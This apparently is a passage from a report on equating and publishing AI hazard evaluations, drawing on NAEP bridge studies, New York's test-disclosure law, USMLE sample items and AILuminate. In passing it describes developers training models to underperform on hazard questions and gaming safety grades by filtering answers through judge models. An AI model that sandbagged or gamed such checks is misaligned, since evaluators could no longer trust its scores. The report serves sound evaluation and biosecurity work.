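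Neither side could settle the question with the existing results, because the pupils and the test had changed at the same time. NAEP therefore ran a *bridge study* in 1988, giving the 1984 and 1986 versions to samples of that year's pupils (Education Week, 1988). Because the samples came from the same population, a difference between their results would point to the test as the cause.

*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, by Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), concluded that reading had declined slightly between 1984 and 1986 at all three ages and had recovered by 1988. The steep drop in the 1986 results probably occurred because NAEP asked the 1984 questions in a different context. Rothman's *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990) quotes the report's advice, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The researchers still didn't fully understand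 the 1986 results, and NAEP left them out of its trend report.

The anomaly matters for anchor design because reusing the same questions had not been enough. NAEP's *Context Effects* (2008) explains that the programme now keeps items together in fixed blocks and doesn't assume that an item's statistics would hold outside its block. The programme releases and replaces only a few blocks after each survey. When it can draw two random samples from the same population, it prefers to link versions through the population rather than through anchor items.

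NAEP still has to change its tests sometimes, and when it does, it uses bridge studies. Suppose pupils averaged 212 points on the old version in the last survey. This year, one random sample of pupils takes the old version and averages 215, while another takes the new version and averages 218. Pupils have improved by 3 points, and the new version adds another 3. Without the bridge study, NAEP would report a gain of 6 points.

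Bridge studies require many test-takers, and the analysis can delay results. When NAEP revised its long-term trend tests in 2004, about 28,000 pupils took the old reading and mathematics tests and 46,000 took the new ones. In 2026 it introduced new content plans for both subjects and let most schools use their own computers. Soldner and Muldoon (2026) say in *What's on the Horizon for the 2026 Nation's Report Card* that separating the effects of these changes from real changes in ability will delay the results until early 2027. The National Assessment Governing Board's *General Session Minutes and Committee Reports* (2026) confirm that the analysis includes bridge studies for the switch in devices.

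### One scale for many AI benchmarks

AI researchers usually change far more than the computer a test runs on. They replace whole benchmarks every year or two as models outgrow them, and developers report scores on different ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind tried to recover a common scale from these scattered results. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark.

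One paper applied the two-parameter formula from item response theory but treated each benchmark as a single item, with the benchmark's slope serving as the item's discrimination.

The method compares models that never took the same test by using other models as anchors. Suppose model A scores 50% on benchmark 1 and 20% on benchmark 2, while model B has taken only benchmark 2 and scores 50%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, model A's 20% puts it 1.39 units below benchmark 2's difficulty. Model B's 50% puts it level with benchmark 2, so it is 1.39 units more capable than model A. When there are many models whose benchmarks overlap, a computer finds the values that best fit all the scores.

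The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark that fixed the scale's zero and unit also made little difference. The broad trend therefore seems fairly solid.

Individual scores are less certain. The formula's mean squared error was 0.0098, so it typically missed by about 10 percentage points. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks were particularly uncertain because few models had done well on them, and Ho and colleagues thought these estimates were probably too high. Hazard evaluators often have the same problem, because their test is new and hard and only one or two models can do much of it.

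Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index sets its scale with two models, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a score with a 90% interval. The two reference models have no interval because their scores are fixed, so uncertainty about them appears in the other models' intervals.

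The index is a linking, since its benchmarks cover subjects as different as mathematics and video. An evaluator can't use it to work out what a model would have scored on a particular hazard test. An increase from 145 to 150 on the index predicts a rise from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Scores on a hazard test would rise with the index at their own rate, which the evaluator could estimate only by running many models on the test.

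### Which requirements AI tests fail

Differences in testing conditions are the most common problem. Ho and colleagues took many of their scores from outside sources that had tested different models with different prompts and tools. In the example above, suppose model A scored 20% with poor tools but would have scored 35% with model B's tools. Model B's lead would then be only 0.62 units. At 0.55 units a year, the difference in tools would account for 1.4 years of apparent progress. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a web article on the same work, lists testing models under the same conditions among the things the field still needs.

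A hazard evaluator has a good reason to change the conditions, because it needs to know what a model can do with the best tools currently available. But it also needs to know how much of any increase came from the model. It can find out by running the old and new models with both sets of tools. Suppose it gets these results:

| | Old tools | New tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% |
| New model | 50% | 66% |

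The new model is only 10 to 14 points better than the old one when both use the same tools, although the published scores rose 26 points, from 40% last year to 66% this year. The evaluator should still use the 66% to choose safeguards, since anyone misusing the new model could have the new tools. In the table, the old model also scores 12 points higher with the new tools, which might justify reviewing its safeguards as well.

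The relative difficulty of questions also varies between model families. Given their overall capability, Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. An anchor made up mostly of programming tasks would therefore overestimate Claude's progress on a broader test. In hazard testing, an anchor with many questions about reading photographs of laboratory results could cause a similar error.

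*Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) proposed measures of how much a score conversion differs between groups. Suppose a 50 on an old hazard form converts to 44 on the new form for one company's models, to 56 for another's, and to 50 overall. If the groups are equally large, the typical gap from the overall conversion is 6 points. The measures divide this gap by the standard deviation of scores on the new form, so a standard deviation of 15 gives 0.4. Exam programmes traditionally start to worry when a conversion is off by half a score point, compared with the 6-point gap here.

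People and models differ even more in what they find difficult. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human results to Epoch AI's method and notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. It replaces the single scale with four separate skills. This is a problem for any hazard threshold based on human experts. If virologists averaged 40% on the old form, running models on both forms won't show what virologists would score on the new one, so some experts have to take the new form too.

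What a test measures can also change between versions. An evaluator whose multiple-choice questions have become too easy may replace them with long laboratory-planning tasks for AI agents. That may be a better test, but no statistical adjustment will make its scores interchangeable with the old ones. The same problem arises when linking scores on harmless questions to scores on hazardous ones.

### Rerunning old models

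AI evaluators have a large advantage over exam programmes because they can give both forms to the same test-taker. A model doesn't get tired, and it doesn't remember the previous form if each question starts a new conversation. An evaluator can therefore put the two forms on one scale without anchor items, by running several old models on the new form and comparing the results with their scores on the old one.

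The number of models limits how precisely an evaluator can estimate the difference in difficulty between forms. Suppose eight old models score 5 points lower on the new form on average, and their individual differences have a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error of the average is 6/√8, or 2.1, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in difficulty runs from about 0 to 10 points. The evaluator can say the new form is probably harder, but not by how much. Running each model several times would remove some of the random variation in the answers, but not any variation that comes from the new form suiting some models better than others.

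Open-weight models are the most convenient reference group because the evaluator can keep them permanently and test them in private. The evaluator can use them to link the old and new forms, then show the new form to a commercial model only once. The main drawback is that the reference models may be much weaker than the model the evaluator wants to test. If they score between 20% and 50% on both forms, their results provide very little evidence of how a score of 80% converts. The evaluator would have to assume that the same relationship holds at higher scores, where its threshold may lie.

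The evaluator would therefore also want a few recent commercial models in the group. Companies withdraw old models, sometimes before the next form is ready, so the evaluator could ask them to keep each tested model available for a fixed period, say two years. The evaluator should confirm that the model is the same version by repeating some harmless questions from the first test. Running a commercial model on the new form exposes the questions to its developer, so the evaluator should use a secure enclave if it can. Otherwise, it should link the forms using models from companies whose next models it doesn't plan to test with that form.

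The lesson of the reading anomaly applies to the rest of the setup. For at least one comparison, the evaluator should keep the old prompt, answer format and scoring model unchanged. Agent tasks also need the same software versions in the test environment, since an update may make a task easier or break it. If several questions share a prompt, the evaluator should keep them together and in the same order, as NAEP does with its blocks.

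The evaluator should then include the linking error in the result. If a model's score has a standard error of 4 points and the conversion between forms adds 2.1, the combined standard error is √(4² + 2.1²), or about 4.5. The increase is small for one link, but it grows over successive forms if the evaluator links each form only to the one before it. The evaluator can instead link each form to two or more earlier ones, as the SAT did, which takes only some extra computing when the test-takers are stored models.

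Sometimes the link will be too weak to use, for example when all the reference models score close to zero on the new form. The evaluator can then start a new series and leave out the comparison, as NAEP did with its 1986 results. It can't carry over the old danger threshold, so it would have to ask experts to set a new one based on the content of the questions, before it sees the new model's score.

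## Choosing and publishing sample questions

When an exam programme moves on to new questions, it can publish some of the old ones. Candidates and teachers use these *released items* to learn the format, so that nobody loses marks by misreading the instructions. Outsiders can check them for mistakes and bias. Released items also help people understand scores. A parent learns more from seeing a question that 60% of fourth-graders got right, along with some of their answers, than from hearing that fourth-graders averaged 215 in reading.

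Secret hazard evaluations need published examples at least as much as exams do, because officials and journalists have to decide whether to believe a result they can't check. Samples can also prevent falsely low scores. If the scoring software accepts only a single letter and a model replies in full sentences, the model may get no marks for questions it can answer. Developers could use a few samples to catch this before the test, but a dishonest developer could also use them to train its model to do badly on questions of that kind.

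### What NAEP releases

According to the Alaska Department of Education's *Public Access to Questions*, NAEP releases about 25% of the items on each assessment. That share comes from the National Assessment Governing Board's 2002 item policy. The Board's *Reporting, Release, and Dissemination of NAEP Results Policy Statement* (2017) gives no percentage. It requires the release of at least one block of questions for each subject and grade with results, though the Board can approve exceptions, for example to protect item security. If a subject has ten blocks at one grade, one block is a tenth of the material. The two rules are compatible, but it is safer to count on one block than on a quarter of the test.

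By 2012 NAEP had more than 3,000 questions online. Most released items come with a scoring guide and sample answers from pupils, and the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction says users can also see how pupils performed on each one. NAEP suggests that teachers build classroom tests from the items and compare their own pupils with those in their state and the country.

Each release is still only a small part of the assessment, because NAEP needs the rest for future surveys. It can't cover every topic and level of difficulty in the blueprint, so it would make a poor practice test. This matters little for NAEP, since pupils have nothing to practise for. Anyone who wants to see the secure questions can use their legal right to inspect them.

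### New York's disclosure law

New York went much further in 1979, when it passed a "truth-in-testing" law after lobbying by consumer and civil rights groups. The law's basic rule survives in the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of test contents*. Within 30 days of reporting scores, a testing agency had to give the state every question that counted towards them, with the answers and the method for converting raw scores. These became public records, and candidates could get copies of the questions and their own answers for a small fee.

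The rule covered only questions that counted toward the score, so agencies could keep unscored pretest questions and any separate anchor test secret. But they couldn't reuse the scored questions. After the law passed, several testing organisations, including the SAT's, adopted similar disclosure policies across the country.

Supporters argued that disclosure let candidates learn from their mistakes and challenge wrong or biased answers. *New York Test-Disclosure Law Illegal, Judge Rules* (Walsh, 1990) gives figures from both sides. The reform group FairTest counted hundreds of challenges to tests from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which then produced the SAT. About a dozen of these challenges succeeded by its count, and four of those led to rescoring. The president of ETS acknowledged four errors on the SAT and its preliminary version between 1980 and 1985, two of which required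 rescoring.

Holland, Lockheed and Nemceff (1982), in *Student Characteristics and the Use of the SAT Test Disclosure Materials*, found that only 4.77% of students at three New York sittings in 1980 asked for their papers, and that these students came from wealthier and better-educated families than the rest. College Board later made a similar point in response to the debate over the law. Low and uneven demand is a fair objection to disclosure as a study aid, but a weaker one to disclosure as a check on the test, because one student who finds an error in the answer key can get the exam rescored for everyone.

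The testing agencies complained mainly about the cost. The Association of American Medical Colleges, which runs the medical school entrance exam (MCAT), argued that it would have to write an expensive new test for every sitting and would eventually run out of usable questions. *Test-Makers File Challenge to N.Y. Disclosure Law* (Walsh, 1990) reports that the College Board put the cost of replacing a disclosed SAT form at more than $300,000. The College Board held the SAT four times a year in New York and six times elsewhere. At that price, disclosing six forms a year would have cost at least $1.8 million, compared with $1.2 million for four. A critic at the New York Public Interest Research Group replied that nothing in the law limited the number of test dates, and that the test makers had cut them to punish the state.

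Copyright proved the stronger argument in court. The medical colleges had sued in 1980 and won a temporary order excusing them from complying. In January 1990 a federal judge, Neal McCurn, ruled that forced disclosure conflicted with copyright law, which expressly protects secure tests. He noted that coaching companies could easily use the published questions. His order applied only to the medical colleges, but College Board, ETS and others filed their own suit three months later. They asked to hold some sittings without disclosure and promised to keep releasing the questions from the four existing sittings.

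The law now has separate rules for different exams. The MCAT's owner has to file one form every four years. Since the 2019–20 test year, College Board has been able to avoid full disclosure by releasing four SAT forms in a year with seven or more regular sittings, or three in a year with four to six. In a year with three or fewer, the quota appears to be one form per sitting.

How this applies to the digital SAT is unclear. The law defines a regular sitting as a main Saturday sitting with paper and pencil. College Board completed the move to digital testing in 2024, so on a literal reading New York has no regular SAT sittings and the quota is zero. A section on computerised tests covers only agencies that gave such a test in the 1994 test year, and its last deadline was in 1999. Another possible reading is that the quotas no longer apply to the SAT, but the original rule would then require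 College Board to disclose a different form for every student, which the legislature is unlikely to have intended.

College Board does publish digital practice material, and its 2024 *Your Commonly Asked Digital SAT Questions* promised thousands more questions for its practice bank. But College Board chooses what goes into that bank, whereas a disclosed paper form was an exam that students had taken. New York also requires agencies that disclose only some sittings to tell candidates at registration which ones, so an agency can't wait to see which form turned out badly and keep that one secret.

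A hazard evaluator could copy this by drawing its sample questions at random before the test and registering the draw. Agencies also have to keep a file of challenges to disclosed questions, with the agency's written replies, and anyone can ask to see it. An evaluator could do the same. It would sometimes have to black out technical details, but readers could still learn how many complaints it had received and how many it had accepted.

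The cost argument is much weaker for AI tests. An SAT form was worth $300,000 to College Board because College Board could reuse it. A cautious evaluator already treats an item as exposed once a company has logged it, so the evaluator loses little by publishing the item after running it on every model it wants to compare. WMDP cost roughly $50 per question, and at that rate replacing 30 published items would cost about $1,500. More demanding questions would cost more, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

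### Whether samples resemble the secret test

People tend to treat published samples as a stand-in for the real exam. *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT on sample items from the programme's website and reported that it performed at or near the pass mark on all three Steps. The paper was one source of the headlines in early 2023 announcing that ChatGPT had passed the USMLE. But no AI system had taken a USMLE exam, because the live questions were secret.

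Researchers at NBME, which had the live exam's statistics, checked what such results could show. In *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*, Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 3.5 all 377 sample items three times each, starting a new session for every item. Two people marked each answer, counting it as correct only if ChatGPT chose the right option and no other. The programme had published the items in 2022, after the model was trained, so ChatGPT couldn't have memorised them.

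| | Sample items | Items on a live form | Score in each run | Correlation with difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 120 | About 280 | 60.8%, 64.2%, 64.2% | 0.22 |
| Step 2 | 120 | About 318 | 70.8%, 67.5%, 71.7% | 0.23 |
| Step 3 | 137 | About 503 | 59.1%, 58.4%, 63.5% | 0.03 |

A candidate needs roughly 60% to pass, so ChatGPT seemed to pass Steps 1 and 2, but Step 3 was more doubtful. NBME builds live forms to strict targets for content and difficulty, while the samples follow a condensed blueprint with looser control. The Step 1 and Step 2 samples were about as hard as live forms, but the Step 3 sample was notably easier. Yaneva and colleagues judged that ChatGPT would probably have scored below 60% on a live Step 3 form in at least two of the three runs. They also didn't test the simulated cases that the live Step 3 exam includes.

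Even a sample of the right difficulty would have been too short to show whether ChatGPT would pass. With 137 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the result was compatible with either a clear pass or a clear fail. ChatGPT also answered 76 items, or 20%, correctly in some runs and incorrectly in others.

Marking rules also affected scores. Kung and colleagues reported 55.1% on Step 1 after leaving out answers they judged indeterminate. When those answers were counted as wrong, as a real candidate's blanks are, the score fell to 36.1%.

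The last column of the table compares ChatGPT's right and wrong answers with the proportion of medical students who had answered each item correctly. The correlations are small, but even a person's would be modest, because luck plays a large part in any single answer. If the proportion correct averaged 70%, with a standard deviation of 15 points across items, a candidate whose chance on each item matched that proportion would produce a correlation of only about 0.33. By that standard, ChatGPT shared some of the students' difficulties on Steps 1 and 2 but almost none on Step 3. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a sample that matches the secret test's difficulty for experts will also match it for models.

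Models have since far surpassed these scores. *Pure Wisdom or Potemkin Villages?* reports that GPT-4 had already reached 84.7% on Step 3 practice questions from a commercial study site, compared with 56.9% for ChatGPT 3.5. But an easy set of sample questions will still overstate the score of any model that isn't close to 100%.

If the sample questions for a hazard test are easier than the real test, a model's high score on them could cause a false alarm. Sample questions that are harder than the real test are more worrying, because a developer could quote its model's low score on them as evidence of safety.

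### How AILuminate divides its prompts

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark that supplied prompts for the double-blind pilot, has a better way of making its public and secret questions comparable, which is to draw both sets at random from one pool. It tests whether a chatbot gives unacceptable answers in 12 categories, from violent crime to indiscriminate weapons. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the two sets, which each have 12,000 prompts, or 1,000 per category. Developers use the practice set to find problems, while the official set stays secret and produces the published grades.

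MLCommons has given conflicting accounts of how many prompts anyone can download. Its benchmark page calls all 12,000 practice prompts public. Ghosh and colleagues say that only 10% of them are openly available and that MLCommons supplies the rest on request. MLCommons' *Technical Users* also lists 1,200 prompts under an open licence, but describes them as a sample of the official test, which would make a tenth of the secret set public. The account by Ghosh and colleagues is more detailed and more plausible, so the open share is probably 1,200 of 24,000 prompts, or 5%.

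MLCommons describes its online practice test as a very close approximation to the official one, but gives no scores to support this. Because the prompts were split at random, we can estimate how much a chatbot's results on the two sets would differ by chance. If it would give unacceptable answers to 2% of the whole pool, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points. If it then gave unacceptable answers to 1.5% of the practice prompts and 2.0% of the official ones, the gap would be almost three standard errors, a sign that its developer had tuned it to the practice prompts. The true margin of error is probably larger, because suppliers could write several prompts as variations on one idea.

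The comparison also requires both tests to be marked the same way. The offline practice test uses an open-source model to judge the answers, while the official test uses a group of models that MLCommons keeps secret. Otherwise, developers could use those models to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect grade without making the chatbot as safe as the grade suggests. Only the online practice test uses the same judges as the official test.

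The 1,200 open prompts show what the test is like but can't replace it. To earn the top grade, a chatbot must give unacceptable answers to no more than 0.1% of prompts, or about one of the 1,200. A chatbot with twice that rate would still have a 9% chance of giving no unacceptable answers on the open set.

MLCommons can publish a random selection because most of the danger lies in the answers. A prompt that asks how to make a bomb doesn't explain how to make one. The benchmark also needs no answer key, since the judges only decide whether a response breaks the rules. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the questions and scoring rules can be dangerous too. A random tenth of such questions would probably include some that the evaluator shouldn't publish.

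### Why a retired item can still be dangerous

Test makers regularly retire questions. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) sets out a plan to replace prompts that no longer distinguish between systems, using item response theory to identify them. Exam programmes can also publish the questions they retire.

A hazardous question is still dangerous after it is retired, even though there are no longer any scores to protect. NAEP releases questions with scoring guides, sample answers and performance data, and doing the same with hazardous questions would increase the danger. The scoring guide would list the correct steps, and the sample answers would be worked solutions. Even the performance data could help someone cause harm, because it would show them which models answered correctly and therefore which product to ask.

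Evaluators often retire questions because they have leaked or because models answer them too easily. Neither reason makes a question safe to publish. A question in one company's logs has reached a few employees at most, and publication would show it to everybody. Even when the best models can easily answer a question, companies add safeguards to stop them from doing so, and anyone could read a published answer without getting past those safeguards. The question itself may also show a beginner what to ask. The case for publishing is stronger if freely available models already give the full answer and standard textbooks contain it.

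Some items become safer with time. A cyber task that depends on a flaw in a particular program is less dangerous once the program's users have installed a fix. But some organisations run outdated software for years, so the evaluator should check how widely people have installed the fix instead of releasing the task on a fixed date. Facts about how a pathogen grows don't become less dangerous in this way.

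Dangerous information can also accumulate over several releases. New York's quotas restart each year, which is harmless for algebra questions. But if a hazard bank covers 12 obstacles to building a weapon, and the evaluator publishes questions about three more of them each year, readers will have a list of all 12 after four years, even if each release looked harmless by itself. Ghosh and colleagues address this problem in AILuminate's marking rules, which treat combining available information into a plan of action as going beyond common knowledge. Evaluators should therefore limit the total they release over the life of a bank, and take account of what other organisations have published.

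Finally, an evaluator can't undo the release of a dangerous item. This justifies keeping an item secret if even one reviewer seriously objects, which is a stricter rule than exam programmes need.

### Deciding what to publish

An evaluator could use the following procedure to decide whether to release an item, redact it or replace it with a surrogate.

1. Before the test, draw a set of candidate items at random from each topic in the blueprint and register the draw.
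2. After the test, hold back any item that the evaluator still needs for scoring, as an anchor or in reserve.
3. Ask at least two experts who didn't write the item to assess the question, the answer options, the scoring rule, the model's answers and the statistics separately. They should consider what each part would add to what an attacker could easily find, including from earlier releases.
4. If every part is safe, publish the whole item, as NAEP does.
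5. If the danger lies in one part, remove that part and test whether readers can work out what is missing. If they can't, and the rest still shows what the item was like, publish it with a note that it is incomplete.
6. If the danger runs through the whole item, write a harmless surrogate and label it clearly as a substitute. The evaluator also needs evidence that the surrogate measures the same ability.
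7. If no surrogate is good enough, publish only the topic and the format, or nothing if even those would help an attacker.

Four invented items show how the procedure might work.

| Item | Where the danger lies | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read a bacterial growth curve from a standard textbook | Nowhere | Release |
| Break into a practice server through a known software flaw | The method, while many systems still have the flaw | Hold, then review |
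| Explain an ordinary laboratory fault whose remedy also has a dangerous use | The scoring rule and the model's answers | Redact |
| Choose which step of a weapon-making procedure to change | The whole item | Replace |

Step 5 is easy to get wrong. A multiple-choice question without its answer key still lists the correct answer among the options, and an expert or a good model may be able to pick it out. Even removing part of the question may not hide the answer. In NBME's experiment, ChatGPT couldn't see the images or other non-text material that belonged to 52 of the sample items. It still answered 41% to 52% of the 27 affected USMLE Step 1 items correctly, well above chance, and sometimes described graphs it had never seen. An evaluator should give a redacted item to an expert who hasn't read the original and to a capable model running on the evaluator's own computers. If either can restore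 the missing part, the evaluator should write a surrogate instead.

A careful evaluator will still publish an unrepresentative sample, because safe questions are easier to release. Suppose 135 questions in a bank of 300 are safe to release, and a model answers 80% of those correctly but only 50% of the other 165. Its overall score is 63.5%, but someone who judged the test by its published questions would expect 80%. The evaluator should report how many of the randomly drawn questions it released, redacted, replaced or withheld, and how the model's score on the released questions compares with its score on the whole test. If a reviewer thinks this comparison would reveal too much about one topic, the evaluator can combine several topics into a single figure.

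## Showing that harmless questions can stand in for hazardous ones

When an evaluator can't publish a hazardous question even with parts removed, it can publish a harmless surrogate. Readers will take a model's score on the surrogates as a sign of its score on the secret test. To justify that inference, the evaluator needs a testable claim, such as "If an ordinary model scores below 45% on these published questions, we are 95% confident that it would score below 60% on our secret test." A claim like "Our sample questions resemble the real ones" is too vague to test.

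Even this claim is only about the secret test. Surrogates can't show whether a score of 60% means that a model could help someone make a weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes sample wording for admitting such gaps. In its example, the evaluator says that a benchmark leaves out pathogens with a history of use as weapons, but that they still consider it informative. An evaluator could add a similar sentence about whatever its surrogates leave out.

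### What readers can learn from surrogates

Sample questions can most easily show a test's format. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 biology evaluations for AI agents, has restricted access, but anyone can download two paired examples with their task prompts. These are enough to show what an agent has to do, and the evaluator only has to confirm that the secret tasks use the same kind of instructions, tools and scoring. Two examples can't show how well a model would do on the full set.

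Surrogates can also show whether the evaluator writes sound questions. The questions in WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, are public, so outsiders have been able to look for flaws. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. Three language models scored 50% to 55% when they saw the answer options without the questions. If the people who wrote WMDP had written a secret test in the same way, readers would have good reason to suspect the same flaw.

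To use surrogate questions to estimate how many of the secret questions are faulty, the evaluator has to show that the same writers and reviewers produced both sets under the same rules, and that nobody polished the surrogates before publication. If experts then check 60 randomly chosen surrogates and find no errors, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the surrogates are faulty. The secret questions could still have more errors, because they rely on specialised facts that fewer people can check.

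Predicting a model's score on the hazardous test is much harder. Two tests may measure different abilities even if both are well written, so the evaluator has to run both on a group of models and compare the results.

### How to validate a prediction

1. Write both sets from one blueprint. Match each hazardous item with a surrogate that has the same format, a similar number of steps and a similar difficulty for experts.
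2. Before publishing the surrogates, have an independent party run both sets on the same models, with the same prompts, tools and number of attempts.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two scores and correct it for measurement error.
4. Calculate how much of the correlation remains after removing the effect of general ability.
5. Work out how far the predictions typically miss.
6. Test the predictions on models that played no part in the earlier steps.

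Ackerman and colleagues warn that a surrogate question can give a misleading result if it only replaces a dangerous organism with a harmless one. Researchers have published much less about laboratory work with the plague bacterium than about work with *E. coli*, but historians have written a good deal about plague as a weapon. A model may therefore have quite different information about the two, and not necessarily less about the dangerous one.

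*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference of this kind in RAND's tests of seven leading models. The researchers asked AI agents to use a protein-design program on a harmless fluorescent protein and on an influenza virus protein. How reliably the agents completed a task depended on the protein. Extra biological detail in the prompt generally helped with the fluorescent protein, but it seemed to make many models do worse on the viral one.

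The wording around a question also affects how accurately models answer it. In another part of the same research, many models scored close to 80% when asked which program could do a particular job. When the question described a realistic project, every model's accuracy dropped, even after the researchers allowed for refusals. Removing a question's context to make it safe might therefore also make it easier.

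Refusals can also make the two scores differ, so the independent party should test versions of the models without safety filters where it can. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the share of dangerous biology prompts refused varied by more than 90 percentage points across 52 models, while nearly all the models answered nearly all the harmless prompts.

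The evaluator has to run these tests before publishing any surrogates, because later training on the public surrogates could raise or lower a model's score on them without changing how dangerous it is. The evaluator should keep some surrogates secret to check for this.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests 12 models on both sets of questions. The models average 50% on the surrogates and 45% on the hazardous questions, with a standard deviation of 15 points on each set, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.80.

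With so few models, the correlation itself is uncertain. Statisticians usually calculate the margin of error by first converting the correlation r to another scale:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Here z is 1.10. Its standard error is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models, so with 12 models it is one third. The 95% interval for z therefore runs from about 0.45 to 1.75, which converts back to a correlation between 0.42 and 0.94, so the surrogates might be an excellent guide or a fairly poor one. Even this interval assumes that the models are independent. If several come from the same families and the 12 provide only as much information as six unrelated models, the interval for the correlation runs from about zero to 0.98.

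*Correcting for unreliability.* Measurement error in either test lowers the correlation. The standard correction is

corrected r = r / √(reliability of surrogates × reliability of hazardous items)

If the reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.80/√0.72, or 0.94, which suggests that the two sets measure nearly the same thing. This figure estimates how error-free scores would correlate, so an evaluator predicting one actual score from another has to use the uncorrected 0.80. The correction also widens the interval, which now runs from 0.49 to above 1, the highest value a correlation can take.

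*Removing general ability.* Stronger models tend to do better on almost everything. Across a group of old and new models, scores on a French grammar test would probably correlate with scores on a virology test, but nobody would accept the grammar test as a surrogate for the virology test. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that scores on its laboratory-protocol benchmark correlated with general reasoning ability across 11 models.

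The evaluator can check for this with a *partial correlation*, which estimates how closely two scores would be related among models of equal general ability. Suppose general ability has a correlation of 0.90 with the surrogate score and 0.85 with the hazardous score. The partial correlation is

(0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.90²) × (1 − 0.85²)) ≈ 0.15

Nearly all of the apparent relationship disappears. A model's score on a general benchmark predicts its secret hazardous score better than the surrogates do (0.85 versus 0.80).

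The partial correlation of 0.15 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to 0.69. If the evaluator corrected all three correlations for measurement error in the two tests, and treated general ability as perfectly measured, it would rise to 0.42. Twelve models are too few to show whether these surrogates measure anything specific to the hazard.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) provides a precedent for this check. It compares results on AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful requests, with models' resistance to attempts to bypass their safeguards. The correlation was 0.72 (interval 0.17 to 0.97) after removing the effect of two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning. The paper treats this as conditional evidence, partly because the two safety measures overlap in content.

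*Prediction error.* With these averages and standard deviations, the best straight-line prediction is

hazardous score = 45 + 0.8 × (surrogate score − 50)

A model that scores 70% on the surrogates is predicted to score 61% on the hazardous questions. The predictions typically miss by about 9 points. After allowing for the small number of models, the 95% prediction interval runs from 38% to 84%. If the danger threshold is 60%, this result is little help in judging whether the model exceeds it. To narrow the margin to 10 points either way, the evaluator would need a correlation of about 0.94 and many more models.

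Low surrogate scores are more useful. A model that scores 45% on the surrogate questions has a predicted score of 41% on the hazardous ones, and the evaluator can be 95% confident that its actual hazardous score is below 59%. The claim at the start of this section comes from this result. The same data can therefore reassure evaluators about weak models while leaving them in doubt about stronger ones.

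The correlation will also be lower among the strongest models, because their scores are closer together. If their surrogate scores vary half as much as those of the full group, a correlation of 0.80 falls to about 0.55. The typical error is still 9 points, but that is large compared with the differences between these models. An evaluator should therefore report the prediction error as well as the correlation.

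*Checking on new models.* A line usually fits the models used to draw it better than it fits others. The evaluator could leave out one company's models at a time, fit the line to the rest and see how well it predicts the missing company's scores. The evaluator should then keep the line unchanged and test it on models released later. This second test is closer to how readers will use the surrogates, and it matters because a method that worked for last year's models may fail after a change in training.

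### The tests evaluators already use

Several well-known biology tests already serve as stand-ins for something more dangerous, although they differ a great deal in how closely they resemble it.

| Test | What it asks | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology section | 1,273 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological threats | Leading models close to the maximum by 2025 |
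| LAB-Bench | Multiple-choice questions on general laboratory research | Leading models close to the maximum by 2025 on the parts used for biorisk |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 322 questions on fixing practical problems in virology experiments | 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 |
| Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark | 1,010 open-ended prompts covering the route to an attack | In a trial on one model, 10% of rated answers were above the lower danger threshold on all three main ratings |

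Epoch AI considers VCT much more informative than the first two. Its questions require practical knowledge useful for working with animal viruses, and its writers tried to choose problems whose answers are not on the internet. FutureHouse's LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general. One section inserts errors into public laboratory protocols and asks the model to find them. Epoch AI questions how closely these errors resemble real mistakes, and points out that someone planning an attack could look up the correct protocol.

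Epoch AI compares many of the WMDP questions to a science quiz, and suggests this may be because WMDP's makers wanted to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models rather than measure practical laboratory skill. WMDP scores can show whether a model has lost a set of textbook facts, but a model that knows those facts may still be unable to explain why an experiment failed.

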